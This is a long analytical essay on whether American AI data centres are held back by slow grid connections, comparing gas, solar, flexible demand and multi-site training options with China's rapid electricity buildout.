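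The Texan freeze was probably too short to reduce the country's computing capacity much. Companies already had nearly $90 billion of data centres under construction in the state, and Industrial Info Resources expected little effect on them in *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion in Active Data Center*. But governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised another pause after she takes office on 19 January 2027. According to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*, she has said she cannot stop projects that already hold permits. Developers with permits therefore have an advantage, and the rest have a strong incentive to get theirs quickly.

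### Is there enough electricity already?

Works in Progress argues that America has enough electricity to run its data centres but struggles to deliver it to them. Engineers size the grid for a few hours of extreme demand each year, so much of it is little used the rest of the time. In 2024, 42 per cent of ERCOT's capacity went unused for half the time. It blames the delays on the first-come, first-served queue, which can hold a valuable project for years behind trivial or imaginary ones, and on the rule that a new plant normally cannot connect until every upgrade needed for peak demand is complete.

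ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, lets a power plant connect before grid upgrades are finished, on condition that it cuts its output when lines are full. This is a large part of why plants connect faster there than anywhere else in the country. Other grids offer a similar service, but developers choose the slower, guaranteed kind for 87 per cent of the capacity requesting connection, because plants with the quicker kind don't qualify for payments for being available when demand peaks.

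The essay proposes using auctions to manage the queue. Developers would bid for places, and grid operators would study small groups of projects quickly throughout the year. The bids would reflect things developers know but officials scoring projects do not, such as whether the neighbours are hostile or endangered birds nest in the trees. Speculators would presumably bid little. An auction would let the best projects start sooner, though they would still need transformers.

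The Works in Progress essay is right that the grid has spare capacity for most of the year. There is plenty on a mild night in April, but very little on the hottest afternoon of August. Those peak hours decide whether a utility can promise a connection, and for them CSIS was right to conclude in 2025 that the country has effectively no spare capacity. Works in Progress itself reports that PJM failed to buy enough future capacity in 2025 and that ERCOT forecasts a shortfall in the summer of 2028. A data centre that can cut its draw at the peak could use much of the spare capacity, but one that must have full power in every hour needs new plants as well as better rules.

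The essay also acknowledges that its reforms would be too slow if AI is a race with consequences for national security. It suggests that other consumers could relieve the grid sooner, because most households pay the same price for electricity at every hour and so have no reason to use less when the grid is strained.

### What regulators have changed

In October 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, directed FERC to consider new rules for connecting consumers that draw more than 20 megawatts. One proposal was to complete connection studies within 60 days for consumers that agree to cut their use when asked. FERC responded on 18 June 2026 with orders to six regional grid operators, which together serve nearly two-thirds of American demand. The orders did not cover ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, because Texas regulates its own grid.

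FERC ordered each operator to justify its rules or propose better ones. It wanted faster studies, protection for other customers against the cost of upgrades, clear rules for data centres with their own power plants, new services for flexible consumers, and a way to study a data centre together with the plant that will serve it. Majkut and colleagues compared the six operators' existing rules with each of these five aims and judged them plausibly adequate in only 6 of the 30 cases. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which covers much of the Great Plains, did best. It already had a process that aims to study most large consumers within 90 days.

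All six had filed proposals by the start of December. PJM's is the most ambitious. It would study new consumers and new power plants together in a 12-month cycle, which PJM expects to be twice as fast as its present process. Data centres could also connect early if they could cut their power use within five minutes of being told to. According to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026), a first failure to comply would bring a 120-day suspension and a second would end the service. MISO, which operates the grid in a band of states from Minnesota to Louisiana, had already proposed a 120-day study for consumers above 200 megawatts that pair with new generation nearby, as Howland (2026) reported in *MISO proposes fast-track large load, generation study process*.

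Few of these changes are in force. On 1 December 2026, comment periods were still open and FERC had not decided on the November proposals. PJM does not expect to take the first applications for its combined study until late November 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). A 12-month study would then finish around the end of 2028, and construction would follow, but PJM expects to run short of power from 2027.

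In October FERC rejected most of an earlier PJM plan. Under the plan, new data centres that had not arranged matching generation would have been the first to lose power in an emergency. FERC found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, as Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*. PJM kept only a registry of large consumers and their locations.

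Reform for power plants began earlier, and there are some signs of progress. On 22 October 2026 Deepak Ramlatchan, a FERC official, said that connecting a plant could now take 375 days at best and roughly two years or more at worst, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). Plants connected in early 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5. That is longer than his figures suggest, most likely because those plants applied years ago under the old rules, while his figures describe what a new applicant can expect. His figures may also leave out the time needed to build upgrades. In June, though, the industry group Advanced Energy United had found no evidence yet that operators were processing requests more quickly, as Howland (2026) reported in *Grid operators making ‘significant progress’ on generator interconnection reform*.

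### Has the wait cost any computing?

CSIS claimed that cloud companies already had more chips than they could power, but it named no company, site or quantity. In a podcast interview in the autumn of 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his problem was that he had chips in inventory that he could not plug in, because he lacked finished buildings close to power. That is a first-hand admission from a very large buyer, but he did not say how many chips there were or how long they had waited.

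When xAI's Memphis data centre opened in 2024, the grid could reportedly supply it with only eight megawatts. The company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines to power its chips. The slow connection cost xAI money and annoyed its neighbours, but it did not stop the company from running 100,000 GPUs.

Counting idle chips would also understate the loss, because a company that expects to wait for power can order fewer chips or send them to another site. Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would build bigger training clusters if it could get the energy. If so, some of the lost computing capacity is in chips that Meta never bought, which outsiders can't count.

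The satellite-analysis company SynMax estimated that about 40 per cent of American AI data centre sites were at risk of missing their 2026 completion dates by more than three months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. The companies involved denied it. The research firm Sightline Climate expected developers to delay or cancel between 30 and 50 per cent of the AI data centres planned for 2026 (TechSpot, 2026). It had counted at least 16 GW due that year, of which only about 5 GW was under construction. Sightline named electrical equipment and power supply as the main obstacles, but shortages of labour and materials also slow building, so grid problems do not explain every delay.

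The effect on a country's total compute depends on how late the sites are. Suppose that planned compute doubles every ten months and that 40 per cent of new capacity always arrives three months late. The country would then have about 92 per cent of the compute it planned, putting it just over a month behind. If half of new capacity always arrived a year late, it would have 72 per cent and be nearly five months behind. These lags are relative to the companies' announced plans, which tend to be optimistic.

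Developers can also avoid the places with the longest waits. Seven-year waits in Northern Virginia have pushed data centres that don't need to be near users, particularly those for training, into other regions. In 2025 CSIS cited forecasts that data centre capacity would more than double in 29 states, and Louisiana and Mississippi, which had almost no capacity before, had attracted multi-gigawatt projects. Virginia was still on course for 20 GW or more by 2030. The seven-year wait is a serious problem for a company that must build in Northern Virginia, but the delay to American AI as a whole is much shorter.

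### The Stargate sites

Stargate is a useful test because Epoch AI tracks all seven of its American sites.

| Site | Planned power | Main supply | Latest reported progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | On-site gas and grid | Six of eight buildings delivered by September 2026, the rest probably running since November |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | On-site gas | Under construction; permit for the full gas plant in November 2026 |
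| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | On-site | Under construction; Oracle has warned of delay |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Mostly on-site | First building framed by March 2026 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Grid | Two buildings about half roofed |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Grid | Foundations under way in spring 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 GW | Probably grid | Some land cleared by February 2026 |

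Abilene is nearly on time. Construction began in the second quarter of 2024, and the first chips were running a little over a year later, much sooner than the three years Huang gave as typical. In April 2026 Epoch AI projected that the site would be complete by the end of September. The last buildings probably started up about a month after that, which is good for large construction. OpenAI dropped a plan to expand the site to 2.1 GW, but it moved that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW.

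The New Mexico site is in more trouble. Oracle, its main tenant, has sent the developers a notice of force majeure, which warns that events outside its control may cause delay. Oracle cited power supply and permits, according to *Siêu dự án AI Stargate 500 tỷ USD mắc kẹt vì thiếu* on the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức. The campus needs up to 2.45 GW of its own generation to open in 2028. Residents and environmental groups opposed the gas turbines and diesel generators originally planned, so the partners proposed fuel cells, which still require gas, a pipeline and environmental permits. The notice may also reduce what Oracle has to pay, so it is not impartial evidence that the site will be late. In September, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* still projected that the site would be operating at the end of 2028.

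This is the clearest sign of power trouble at any Stargate site, and it has arisen at a campus designed to avoid waiting for a grid connection. About 5.4 of the 9.6 GW planned across the seven sites will come wholly or mainly from on-site plants. The large sites in Wisconsin and Michigan will rely on the grid, but neither is due to be finished until the end of 2028. Local opposition could still affect the Michigan site, and Lordstown has already banned further data centres. No Stargate campus has yet had to start up on a new grid connection alone, so Abilene's punctuality is a poor guide to how quickly the grid can supply the others.

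## Ways to power data centres without waiting for the grid

Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) makes the fullest case that slow grid connections will not cause the United States to lose its lead in AI. Epoch AI accepts that China builds power plants faster and that American developers have real trouble getting electricity. But it thinks most people have misread the history of American generation, which stayed flat for decades because demand did. If customers had wanted much more power than utilities could supply, prices would have risen, but after inflation they have hardly changed in twenty years.

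In the most advanced data centres, the chips cost roughly ten times as much as the power, so electricity could triple in price and still be far cheaper than the chips. A company that can afford the chips will therefore pay extra to get power sooner. Epoch AI assumes that American AI will need about 100 GW by 2030, or around 10 per cent of the country's peak capacity, and thinks gas, solar and flexible demand could each cover tens of gigawatts. It concludes that power shortages will add "months — but not years" to construction.

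The flat prices are good evidence that supply kept up with demand in the past, but by the same test it may now be lagging in at least one region. Wholesale electricity in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states cost 76 per cent more in early 2026 than a year before. Ostrovsky reports that an independent monitor blamed data centres for up to a quarter of the rise, although some observers blame bad forecasts by the grid operator instead.

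Delays of a few months can also matter. If every new site opened six months late while planned compute doubled every ten months, the country would have only about two-thirds of the compute it had planned. Much therefore depends on how far extra spending can shorten delays.

### Gas turbines on site

A gas turbine burns fuel in compressed air and uses the hot gas to spin a generator. A simple-cycle plant lets the exhaust escape, while a combined-cycle plant uses it to make steam for a second turbine, which gets more electricity from the same fuel. AI companies that need power quickly often choose small simple-cycle turbines based on jet engines. These can cost over 50 per cent more than combined-cycle plants, but Epoch AI found that smaller simple-cycle turbines take 18 to 24 months from order to operation, compared with 36 to 48 months for large combined-cycle ones. Renting existing turbines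 is even faster.

xAI has gone furthest with this approach. It brought a 140-megawatt data centre into operation in 122 days, rented turbines before it had a full grid connection, and even took apart a gas plant overseas to ship it to America. For its second Memphis data centre, Colossus 2, it put a power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. According to a lawsuit by the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, xAI installed the turbines there between August and December 2025, and by April 2026 the site had at least 27, with a combined capacity of 495 megawatts.

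xAI saved time by starting without air permits. It argued that the turbines were exempt because they stood on trailers and so counted as mobile. On 30 October 2026 a federal judge, Debra Brown, rejected that argument and allowed the case to proceed, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. She had not yet ruled on the NAACP's request for an injunction. The Justice Department had asked the court to dismiss the case because Colossus 2 supports national security operations, but the court refused. xAI had 59 turbines at the site by July. In August it promised to replace the unpermitted ones with a larger, permitted plant, which could take at least a year, as Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports.

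The permits exist to limit pollution. Researchers at the University of Tennessee found that nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, spiked in neighbourhoods near xAI's first Memphis site after the company installed turbines there. The NAACP estimates that the 27 turbines at Southaven could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, a figure the court has not tested. A developer that applies for permits first will probably take longer than xAI did.

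Turbines have also become much harder to get. In December 2025 Epoch AI added up the production plans of GE Vernova and Siemens, two of the three largest makers, and found that they could build over 200 GW by 2030. That total has to supply the whole world, and American customers provided only 20 to 40 per cent of the makers' revenue. At the time, GE Vernova's orders ran into 2028. A year later it was selling production slots for 2030, 2031 and 2032, and it expected that by the end of 2027 it would have sold every slot through 2032, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027*. The wait for some large turbines is more than five years, according to a report from Oak Ridge, a US government laboratory. A company that orders a large turbine today may therefore get power no sooner from on-site gas than from the grid.

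Buyers have behaved as Epoch AI predicted. GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt of gas capacity to be almost 50 per cent higher in 2026 than in 2025, according to ServerNews's Russian-language report *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд*. The queue has still grown, because higher prices affect who gets turbines much sooner than they increase the number factories can make. GE Vernova plans to make 30 GW a year by 2030, and its chief executive, Scott Strazik, said he saw no need to invest more to meet current demand.

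AI companies could still buy other customers' places in the queue for gas turbines, as Epoch AI suggests, since data centre operators make up only about a fifth of GE Vernova's gas customers. That would help AI, but if the seller were an American utility, the public grid would lose the capacity that the data centre gained.

On-site plants also need spare equipment because they have no grid to fall back on. A site that needs 200 megawatts might install five 50-megawatt turbines so it can keep running when one stops. In their study of off-grid power, Newkirk and colleagues gave each gas plant enough diesel generators to run the entire site.

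Not every developer has a chip owner's money. Latitude Media's *The great electron race* reports that Fermi, a start-up planning what it says will be the country's largest combined-cycle gas plants at an AI campus in Texas, lost a third of its market value in a day when a prospective tenant pulled out of a $150 million deal to help pay for construction. Epoch AI's ten-to-one ratio explains why a company with chips would pay for turbines, but a developer still looking for a tenant has to raise the money some other way.

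Companies are still planning larger plants. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of no AI data centre with plans for more than 1 GW of off-grid generation. GE Vernova now has a contract to supply just under 8 GW for a single SoftBank site in Ohio, and SoftBank has already paid more than half the price. Most of the equipment will not ship until 2028 and 2029.

### Solar panels and batteries

Solar power avoids the wait for turbines. Epoch AI thinks America can make or import about as many panels and batteries as it could install, and that the delays come from permits, installation and connecting to the grid. If the country kept adding 40 GW a year, its rate in 2024, it would have another 200 GW in five years. Epoch AI estimates that this could support 40 GW of data centre demand, dividing the added capacity by five. A developer could avoid the grid by building panels and batteries beside the data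 centre, but in December 2025 Epoch AI knew of no gigawatt-scale site that planned to run mainly on solar.

Newkirk and colleagues studied whether such a site would make economic sense. They modelled a training data centre with 100,000 GPUs at 4,317 places across the continental United States. For each place, they compared a grid connection, an off-grid gas plant, and two off-grid solar designs. They simulated hourly weather, battery charging from surplus solar power, and equipment ageing to find the cheapest design that could run the whole site for at least 99 per cent of the hours in a year.

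The solar designs differ in the kind of current they use. Panels, batteries and chips all work on direct current (DC), while the grid uses alternating current (AC). A site that uses DC throughout needs no inverters to convert between the two and loses less energy, which makes its electricity 18 per cent cheaper on average.

| Supply | Time until it runs | Cost per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Solar and batteries, all DC | 2 years | 27 cents in West Texas |
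| Solar and batteries, AC | 2 years | 33 cents in West Texas |
| Off-grid gas with diesel backup | 4 years, or 3 if turbines arrive early | 25 to 30 cents for plants of 10 to 20 megawatts, much less for large ones |
| Grid connection | 2.5 to 5 years | 5.5 cents in Houston, 18.5 cents in southeastern California |

Solar costs depend more on a site's worst five days than on its total sunshine over the year, because the batteries have to last through those days. A dry site in western Colorado gets almost the same sunshine in a year as a foggy one in northern California, but its electricity costs 21 cents, compared with 61 cents at the California site.

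On these costs alone, the grid is cheaper than off-grid power almost everywhere. The researchers then added the value of the computing a company loses while it waits, based on the market rent of $2.40 an hour for an H100 GPU. With that included, all-DC solar was the cheapest choice in 85 per cent of places and the grid in the other 15 per cent. When they assumed gas plants would take three years instead of four, solar was cheapest in about 55 per cent of places, gas in 35 per cent and the grid in 9 per cent.

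By a rough calculation, opening a site of 100,000 GPUs one year earlier would earn enough to cover the extra cost of more expensive electricity for over eight years. At $2.40 an hour each, the GPUs bring in about $2.1 billion a year. The site uses at most 1.15 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so paying 27 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 5.5 adds no more than $250 million to the annual bill.

The result probably overstates solar's advantage. For lack of better data, the study takes its grid waits from the queue for power plants, which is longer than most data centres' wait. Where a utility can connect a data centre in two years, solar is no faster. The study also counts the full rent as lost, although a company that expects a delay can send its chips elsewhere or buy them later, when better ones are on sale. In half of the places studied, solar beats the grid only if a GPU-hour is worth more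 than $1.61, and it may well be worth less after subtracting the cost of the chip.

Doubts about the DC equipment matter less because developers could use the AC design instead. Some of the DC equipment is not yet on the market, and nobody has proved a complete system above 100 megawatts. But the AC design also takes two years, and in West Texas its electricity costs only about six cents more per kilowatt-hour. That is some $70 million a year for a site that could earn $2.1 billion.

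Land may be the most serious obstacle for the largest sites. Epoch AI estimates that 1 GW of panels covers about 30 square kilometres. By its one-in-five rule, a 1 GW data centre would need about 5 GW of panels, covering 150 square kilometres, or two and a half times the area of Manhattan. The United States has plenty of sunny land, but Newkirk and colleagues assumed that companies could acquire it without delay. A two-year schedule leaves little time to resolve disputes with neighbours.

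Solar suits training better than inference. A site that meets the 99 per cent standard could be short of power for up to 88 hours a year. A training run can stop and resume from a saved copy, as it already does when chips fail, but a chatbot's customers would notice the interruption. The researchers found that, everywhere in the country, raising availability to 99.9 per cent would cost more than the extra computing was worth.

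### Using less power at the peak

Data centres that use less electricity when demand peaks could draw on much of the grid's idle capacity. Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that American grids could take on 76 GW of new data centres if those data centres cut their annual electricity use by 0.25 per cent, and 126 GW if they cut it by 1 per cent.

A load that runs constantly uses 0.25 per cent of its annual electricity in 22 hours. But the data centres would rarely have to shut down. The Duke researchers spread the reduction over about 85 hours, so the average cut is about a quarter of the load. Each cut lasts 1.7 hours on average, so there would be about 50 a year. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a similar deal, with cuts of 25 per cent for two hours at a time, totalling fewer than 200 hours a year.

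A data centre can make such a cut by slowing its chips, moving work to another region, or running on its own batteries or generators. Batteries suit these brief cuts, since most run down after a few hours. The International Energy Agency expects data centres worldwide to install 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030, according to TechRepublic. xAI already does something similar at its first Memphis site, which uses grid power when demand is low and its own generation when demand peaks.

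The Duke estimate compares new demand with each region's past peaks. It does not account for whether lines within the region could carry the power to a particular site, so a data centre in a congested area might still have to wait for a new line or substation. It also assumes that all the new data centres cut their use when the grid needs them to. If half of them refused, the grid would still have room for the flexible ones, but the rest would need new power plants.

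Losing 0.25 per cent of a year's computing costs an operator far less than opening a year late. Operators are still reluctant to make cuts, partly because cloud companies promise their customers nearly uninterrupted service, and the industry has built its data centres and contracts around that promise. Operators also dislike being forced to make cuts. When PJM proposed in 2025 to make cuts mandatory if too few data centres volunteered, technology companies objected that it was singling them out for worse service than existing customers received. Epoch AI thinks they were objecting to that plan more than to flexibility itself. PJM's latest proposal rewards flexibility with an earlier connection, and operators' response to it will show whether Epoch AI is right.

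Google has agreed to make such cuts in Indiana and Tennessee, EPRI has begun a project to demonstrate them in working electricity markets, and the start-up Emerald AI is developing the technique with Oracle and Nvidia. These projects are small compared with Duke's estimate of 76 GW. Epoch AI itself suspects that the estimate is too optimistic, because nobody has tried flexible demand on close to that scale. In July 2026 Ostrovsky still described the plans for solving the technical problems as early proposals.

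### Spreading a training run over many sites

A country with plenty of power may still have no single site that can power the largest training run, which EPRI forecasts could need 4 to 16 GW in 2030. Arciniegas Rueda, Bain and colleagues (2025) judged in *Accelerating Large-Scale Grid Infrastructure Projects to Win the AI Race* that the most feasible single site, at Rockport, Indiana, could have about 4.2 GW by then.

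Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10 GW training run divided among 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and a 4,800-kilometre ring of optical fibre would connect them. Together, the sites would hold about 3.7 million GPUs and carry out 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations in 100 days, about 100 times as many as Grok 4's training took.

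The design relies on data parallelism. Each site keeps a complete copy of the model, processes its share of a large batch of text, and calculates how to adjust the model's internal numbers, or parameters. The sites then combine their results, apply the same adjustment to every copy, and begin the next batch. The distance between sites matters only while they combine results.

Epoch AI assumes batches of 1.1 billion tokens, near the point where larger batches bring little further benefit. Processing 2,000 trillion tokens in 100 days then takes about 1.8 million batches, or one every 4.8 seconds. To lengthen the run by no more than 5 per cent, the sites must combine their results in less than a quarter of a second. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel round the ring. Sending the data takes longer, because the model has 72 trillion parameters of 16 bits each. A link carrying 6 petabits a second,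 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, would take about 190 milliseconds to send them. The total is about 220 milliseconds, so the run would take at most 105 days.

The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the $90 billion needed for the buildings. The example is deliberately demanding. Developers now use much of their compute to produce synthetic data and let models practise tasks, and both are easier to divide among sites than this kind of training.

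The design's power supply looks less convincing than its network. The gas plants have spare capacity because their owners built them to meet peak demand. Rock Springs in Maryland, which has the most to spare, produces only 2 per cent of what it could in a year. In a heatwave the grid would need that capacity, so the data centres would have to use less power or find another supply, as in the Duke estimate. Epoch AI points out that a site short of power could process a smaller share of each training batch. That works well when one site is short, but all 23 are in the eastern half of the country, and a single heatwave could affect many of them at once. Epoch AI also doubts that these particular plants could spare so much power.

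Developers have already used the method on a smaller scale. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among neighbouring buildings, Nvidia tested the method on a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, and Microsoft plans to link large sites in different regions. All of them use dedicated fibre. Training over the public internet is much harder because a home connection uploads only about 60 megabits a second. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, training this way is unlikely to match the leading developers' compute before 2030.

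Companies still prefer to train a model on a single campus when they can. A network of sites adds points of failure and needs permits from several states, and some future training method might require the chips to exchange far more data. Epoch AI expects developers to split training runs across sites mainly when the runs need more than 10 GW. Even so, if a country has enough power elsewhere, a shortage at its best site need not limit the largest model it can train.

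### How much power there could be by 2030

The most careful estimate of new American supply comes from RAND's *Assessing the United States' Additional AI Power Capacity by 2030* (2025). It starts with more than 1,000 GW of planned power plants and batteries and, based on past completion rates, expects developers to finish 151 GW. Of that, 77 GW could be relied on at peak demand. Subtracting 44 GW for old plants due to close leaves the grid with a gain of just 33 GW. RAND's *How Much More Power Can the U.S. Grid Provide for AI?* (2026) adds 49 GW from resources on the customer's side of the electricity meter ("behind-the-meter"), for a total of 82 GW.

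RAND is referring here to solar panels and batteries on customers' premises, which reduce what those customers take from the grid when demand peaks, rather than to data centres' own plants. RAND's yearly figures also appear to include 12 GW of capacity that already existed in 2024. Without that capacity, the total would be about 70 GW.

The estimate overstates how useful batteries are to data centres and understates the contribution of gas. Batteries provide 50 of the 77 GW, but they only store electricity, so they are less useful to a data centre that runs all night than to a grid with a short evening peak. For gas, RAND found a net gain of only 2 GW because it used plans from October 2024, before the rush for turbines, and left out the plants that AI companies are building for themselves. The rating agency Moody's expects 45 GW of new plants to serve data centres by 2030, with about 30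 per cent of that capacity (13 or 14 GW) on the data centres' own sites, according to Insider.gr's Greek-language report *ΗΠΑ*.

The America First Policy Institute reports that the US Department of Energy found forecasts of 35 to 108 GW of extra data centre demand by 2030. RAND's total of 82 GW falls within that range, but it is less than the 103 to 197 GW of extra peak demand that Niskanen Center's *The arithmetic of availability* projects for all users together.

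| Route | Possible contribution by 2030 | Source | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| New gas plants | over 100 GW, about 80 GW of it dependable | Epoch AI | Turbine queues; other customers need much of it |
| New solar | about 40 GW | Epoch AI | Slow grid connections, or large areas of land |
| Flexible data centres | 76 to 126 GW | Norris and colleagues | Operators' willingness; local power lines |
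| Grid plants and batteries, after closures | 33 GW | RAND | Almost all of the growth is in Texas |
| Other customers' solar and batteries | 49 GW | RAND | Seems to include 12 GW from 2024 |

Adding these figures together would count some plants twice, because RAND's total includes some of Epoch AI's gas and solar plants. Flexible load is the only large item that needs few new plants, and RAND left it out by assuming that data centres always take full power. If even a third of the Duke estimate proved practical, it would provide 25 GW, nearly as much as RAND expects the whole grid to gain.

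Keeping old plants open would help too. Coal accounts for 31 of the 44 GW due to close, and a utility can postpone a closure much faster than it can build a replacement. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026) models a future in which data centre demand grows 30 per cent faster than Rhodium had previously assumed. In that scenario, little additional generation comes online by 2030, and existing coal and gas plants run for more hours instead.

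RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) estimates that government reforms could release another 92 to 297 GW by 2030. The largest part, 65 to 130 GW, would come from better connection rules, such as letting new plants share the connections of existing ones. Backup and on-site generators could provide 11 to 106 GW, depending on how many owners took part. These ranges are so wide that the estimate is better evidence that the options exist than of how much power they will deliver. Most of the reforms would need to begin soon to have much effect by 2030.

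In RAND's estimate, Texas gains 69 of the 82 GW. PJM, whose region includes Northern Virginia, loses slightly more capacity than it gains, partly because it had paused its queue and RAND forecast no further projects there. Developers who want new grid power therefore have a strong reason to build in Texas, despite the threat of another pause there.

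## China: plentiful electricity and scarce chips

How much America's slow grid connections matter depends on the position of its main rival, China. China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States, according to The Straits Times' *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*. It added 543 GW of generating capacity that year and plans about 1,500 GW more by 2030. OpenAI calls China's lead in building capacity the "electron gap" and has warned that America cannot keep its advantage in AI while the gap persists.

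China's lead over the United States in electricity is wide by any measure, though comparing capacity in gigawatts exaggerates it. But China has far fewer AI chips to run on its electricity than the United States does.

### What 543 gigawatts comes to

Solar made up 315 GW of the new capacity and wind 119 GW, according to pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). Neither runs at full output for much of the year. The capacity factors below use each kind of plant's output and average capacity for the year, from the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026).

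| Source | Added in 2025, GW | Capacity factor | Average output of the new plants, GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 315 | 13% | 40 |
| Wind | 119 | 22% | 26 |
| Thermal (mostly coal) | 91 | 48% | 44 |
| Hydro and nuclear | 14 | 44% | 6 |
| Total | about 540 | 22% | about 117 |

So the new plants could supply about 117 GW on average, a little over a fifth of their headline capacity. Coal provided a sixth of the new capacity but more than a third of the potential output. Capacity and output also differ across China's whole power system, where wind and solar made up 47.3 per cent of capacity at the end of 2025 but only 22 per cent of the year's output, according to the State Council of China (2026).

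Actual generation rose by less than 117 GW. It grew 4.8 per cent, or roughly 485 terawatt-hours, an average of 55 GW over the year. Many of the new plants opened partway through 2025, and thermal plants ran less. Thermal capacity grew by 6.3 per cent while thermal output fell by 0.7 per cent, so solar and wind supplied nearly all the growth. CGTN (2026) reported that the average Chinese power plant ran for the equivalent of 3,119 hours at full power, 312 fewer than the year before.

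Even 55 GW is nearly twice what all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would draw at full power. Other customers used that electricity, and they will take most of the future growth too. The Business Times reports that the research firm BloombergNEF expects data centres to account for only 6 per cent of the growth in Chinese demand between 2024 and 2030, against 38 per cent in the United States. A Chinese data centre therefore draws on a power system that is already expanding quickly to supply factories and electric cars.

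Forecasts of China's capacity growth over the next five years differ widely. In China's official power-system plan for 2026 to 2030, total capacity rises by 1,510 GW, from 3,890 to 5,400 GW, while BloombergNEF projects additions of more than 3,400 GW, almost six times the American figure. At the 2025 pace, China would reach the official total in under three years. That total may be cautious, since the planners list it as an expectation rather than a binding target.

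### From the western deserts to the racks

China's best sun and wind, and much of its hydropower, are in the west and north, while most of its cities and factories are near the east coast. Since the early 2000s the government has moved power east, increasingly on ultra-high-voltage lines. Doubling a line's voltage halves the current needed to carry the same power and cuts the energy lost as heat by three-quarters, because that loss depends on the square of the current. China had 43 ultra-high-voltage lines by July 2026 and could move more than 380 GW between regions, according to *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li and Chi, Global Times, 2026).

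Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda (2025) compare two power transmission lines in *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight*, a RAND working paper. China built the Jinping–Sunan line in under three years, between 2009 and 2012. It carries 7.2 GW of hydropower about 2,070 kilometres from Sichuan to Jiangsu. TransWest Express, an American line designed to carry 3 GW of wind power from Wyoming to the Southwest, is little more than half as long, but it took over 15 years to get from proposal to groundbreaking in 2023.

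The comparison is somewhat unfair, since it sets Chinese construction time against American permitting time and leaves out however long the Chinese spent planning. But the two countries do build differently. China's central government decided that the western corridors would be built, state-owned companies paid for them, and eastern provinces had to take the power whether or not it was the cheapest available. No American authority can do any of those things for a line that crosses several states.

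The "East Data, West Computing" programme, which the national planning agency launched in 2022, moves computing to where the power is instead. It set up eight national computing clusters and directs work that can tolerate a short delay, such as training and storage, to the western ones. Services that must respond immediately stay near their users in the east. Kalra and colleagues report that by mid-2024 the state had directly invested over $6.1 billion and attracted another $28 billion. According to official figures, the signal delay between eastern and western sites is under 20 milliseconds, which is short enough for most chatbot uses.

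Companies have a financial reason to build data centres in the west, where building and running one costs only 50 to 70 per cent as much as in the east, according to *The Race to Power AI* in Beijing Review (Pochelyntsev, 2026). In August 2026 the Inner Mongolian cities of Hohhot and Ulanqab signed 13 computing projects worth $20.3 billion with ByteDance's cloud business, the chip designer Cambricon and others. David Fishman, a consultant in Shanghai, told Bloomberg that connecting a new data centre to the grid is "a non-issue in China".

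Some data centres will take part of their power straight from wind and solar farms. The first large project of this kind started in May 2026 at Zhongwei, in the north-western region of Ningxia. *US-China AI war boils down to a contest over electricity* (Xie, 2026) reports that it has 500 megawatts of solar panels, with 1,500 megawatts of wind turbines to follow. At the national capacity factors, those plants would together average about 400 megawatts. Their output will vary with the weather, so the data centres will still need batteries or the grid. The official plan encourages more such direct lines, particularly around the national computing clusters.

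Local governments also subsidise the use of Chinese chips. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that ran on them. Technology companies had complained that the domestic chips used more power than Nvidia's. The subsidy uses China's plentiful electricity to compensate for this inefficiency.

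### Waste, shortages and idle computers

China wastes a significant share of its wind and solar power because it has built panels and turbines faster than the transmission lines and storage needed to use their output. The official target is to use about 90 per cent of potential output nationally, though the target is as low as 85 per cent in some regions. At 2025 volumes, a 10 per cent loss would be about 256 terawatt-hours, close to what all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of that year would use if they ran at full power for a year. Little of this power is practical for AI, because most of it is available only at certain hours and in remote places, and companies that have bought accelerators want to run them day and night.

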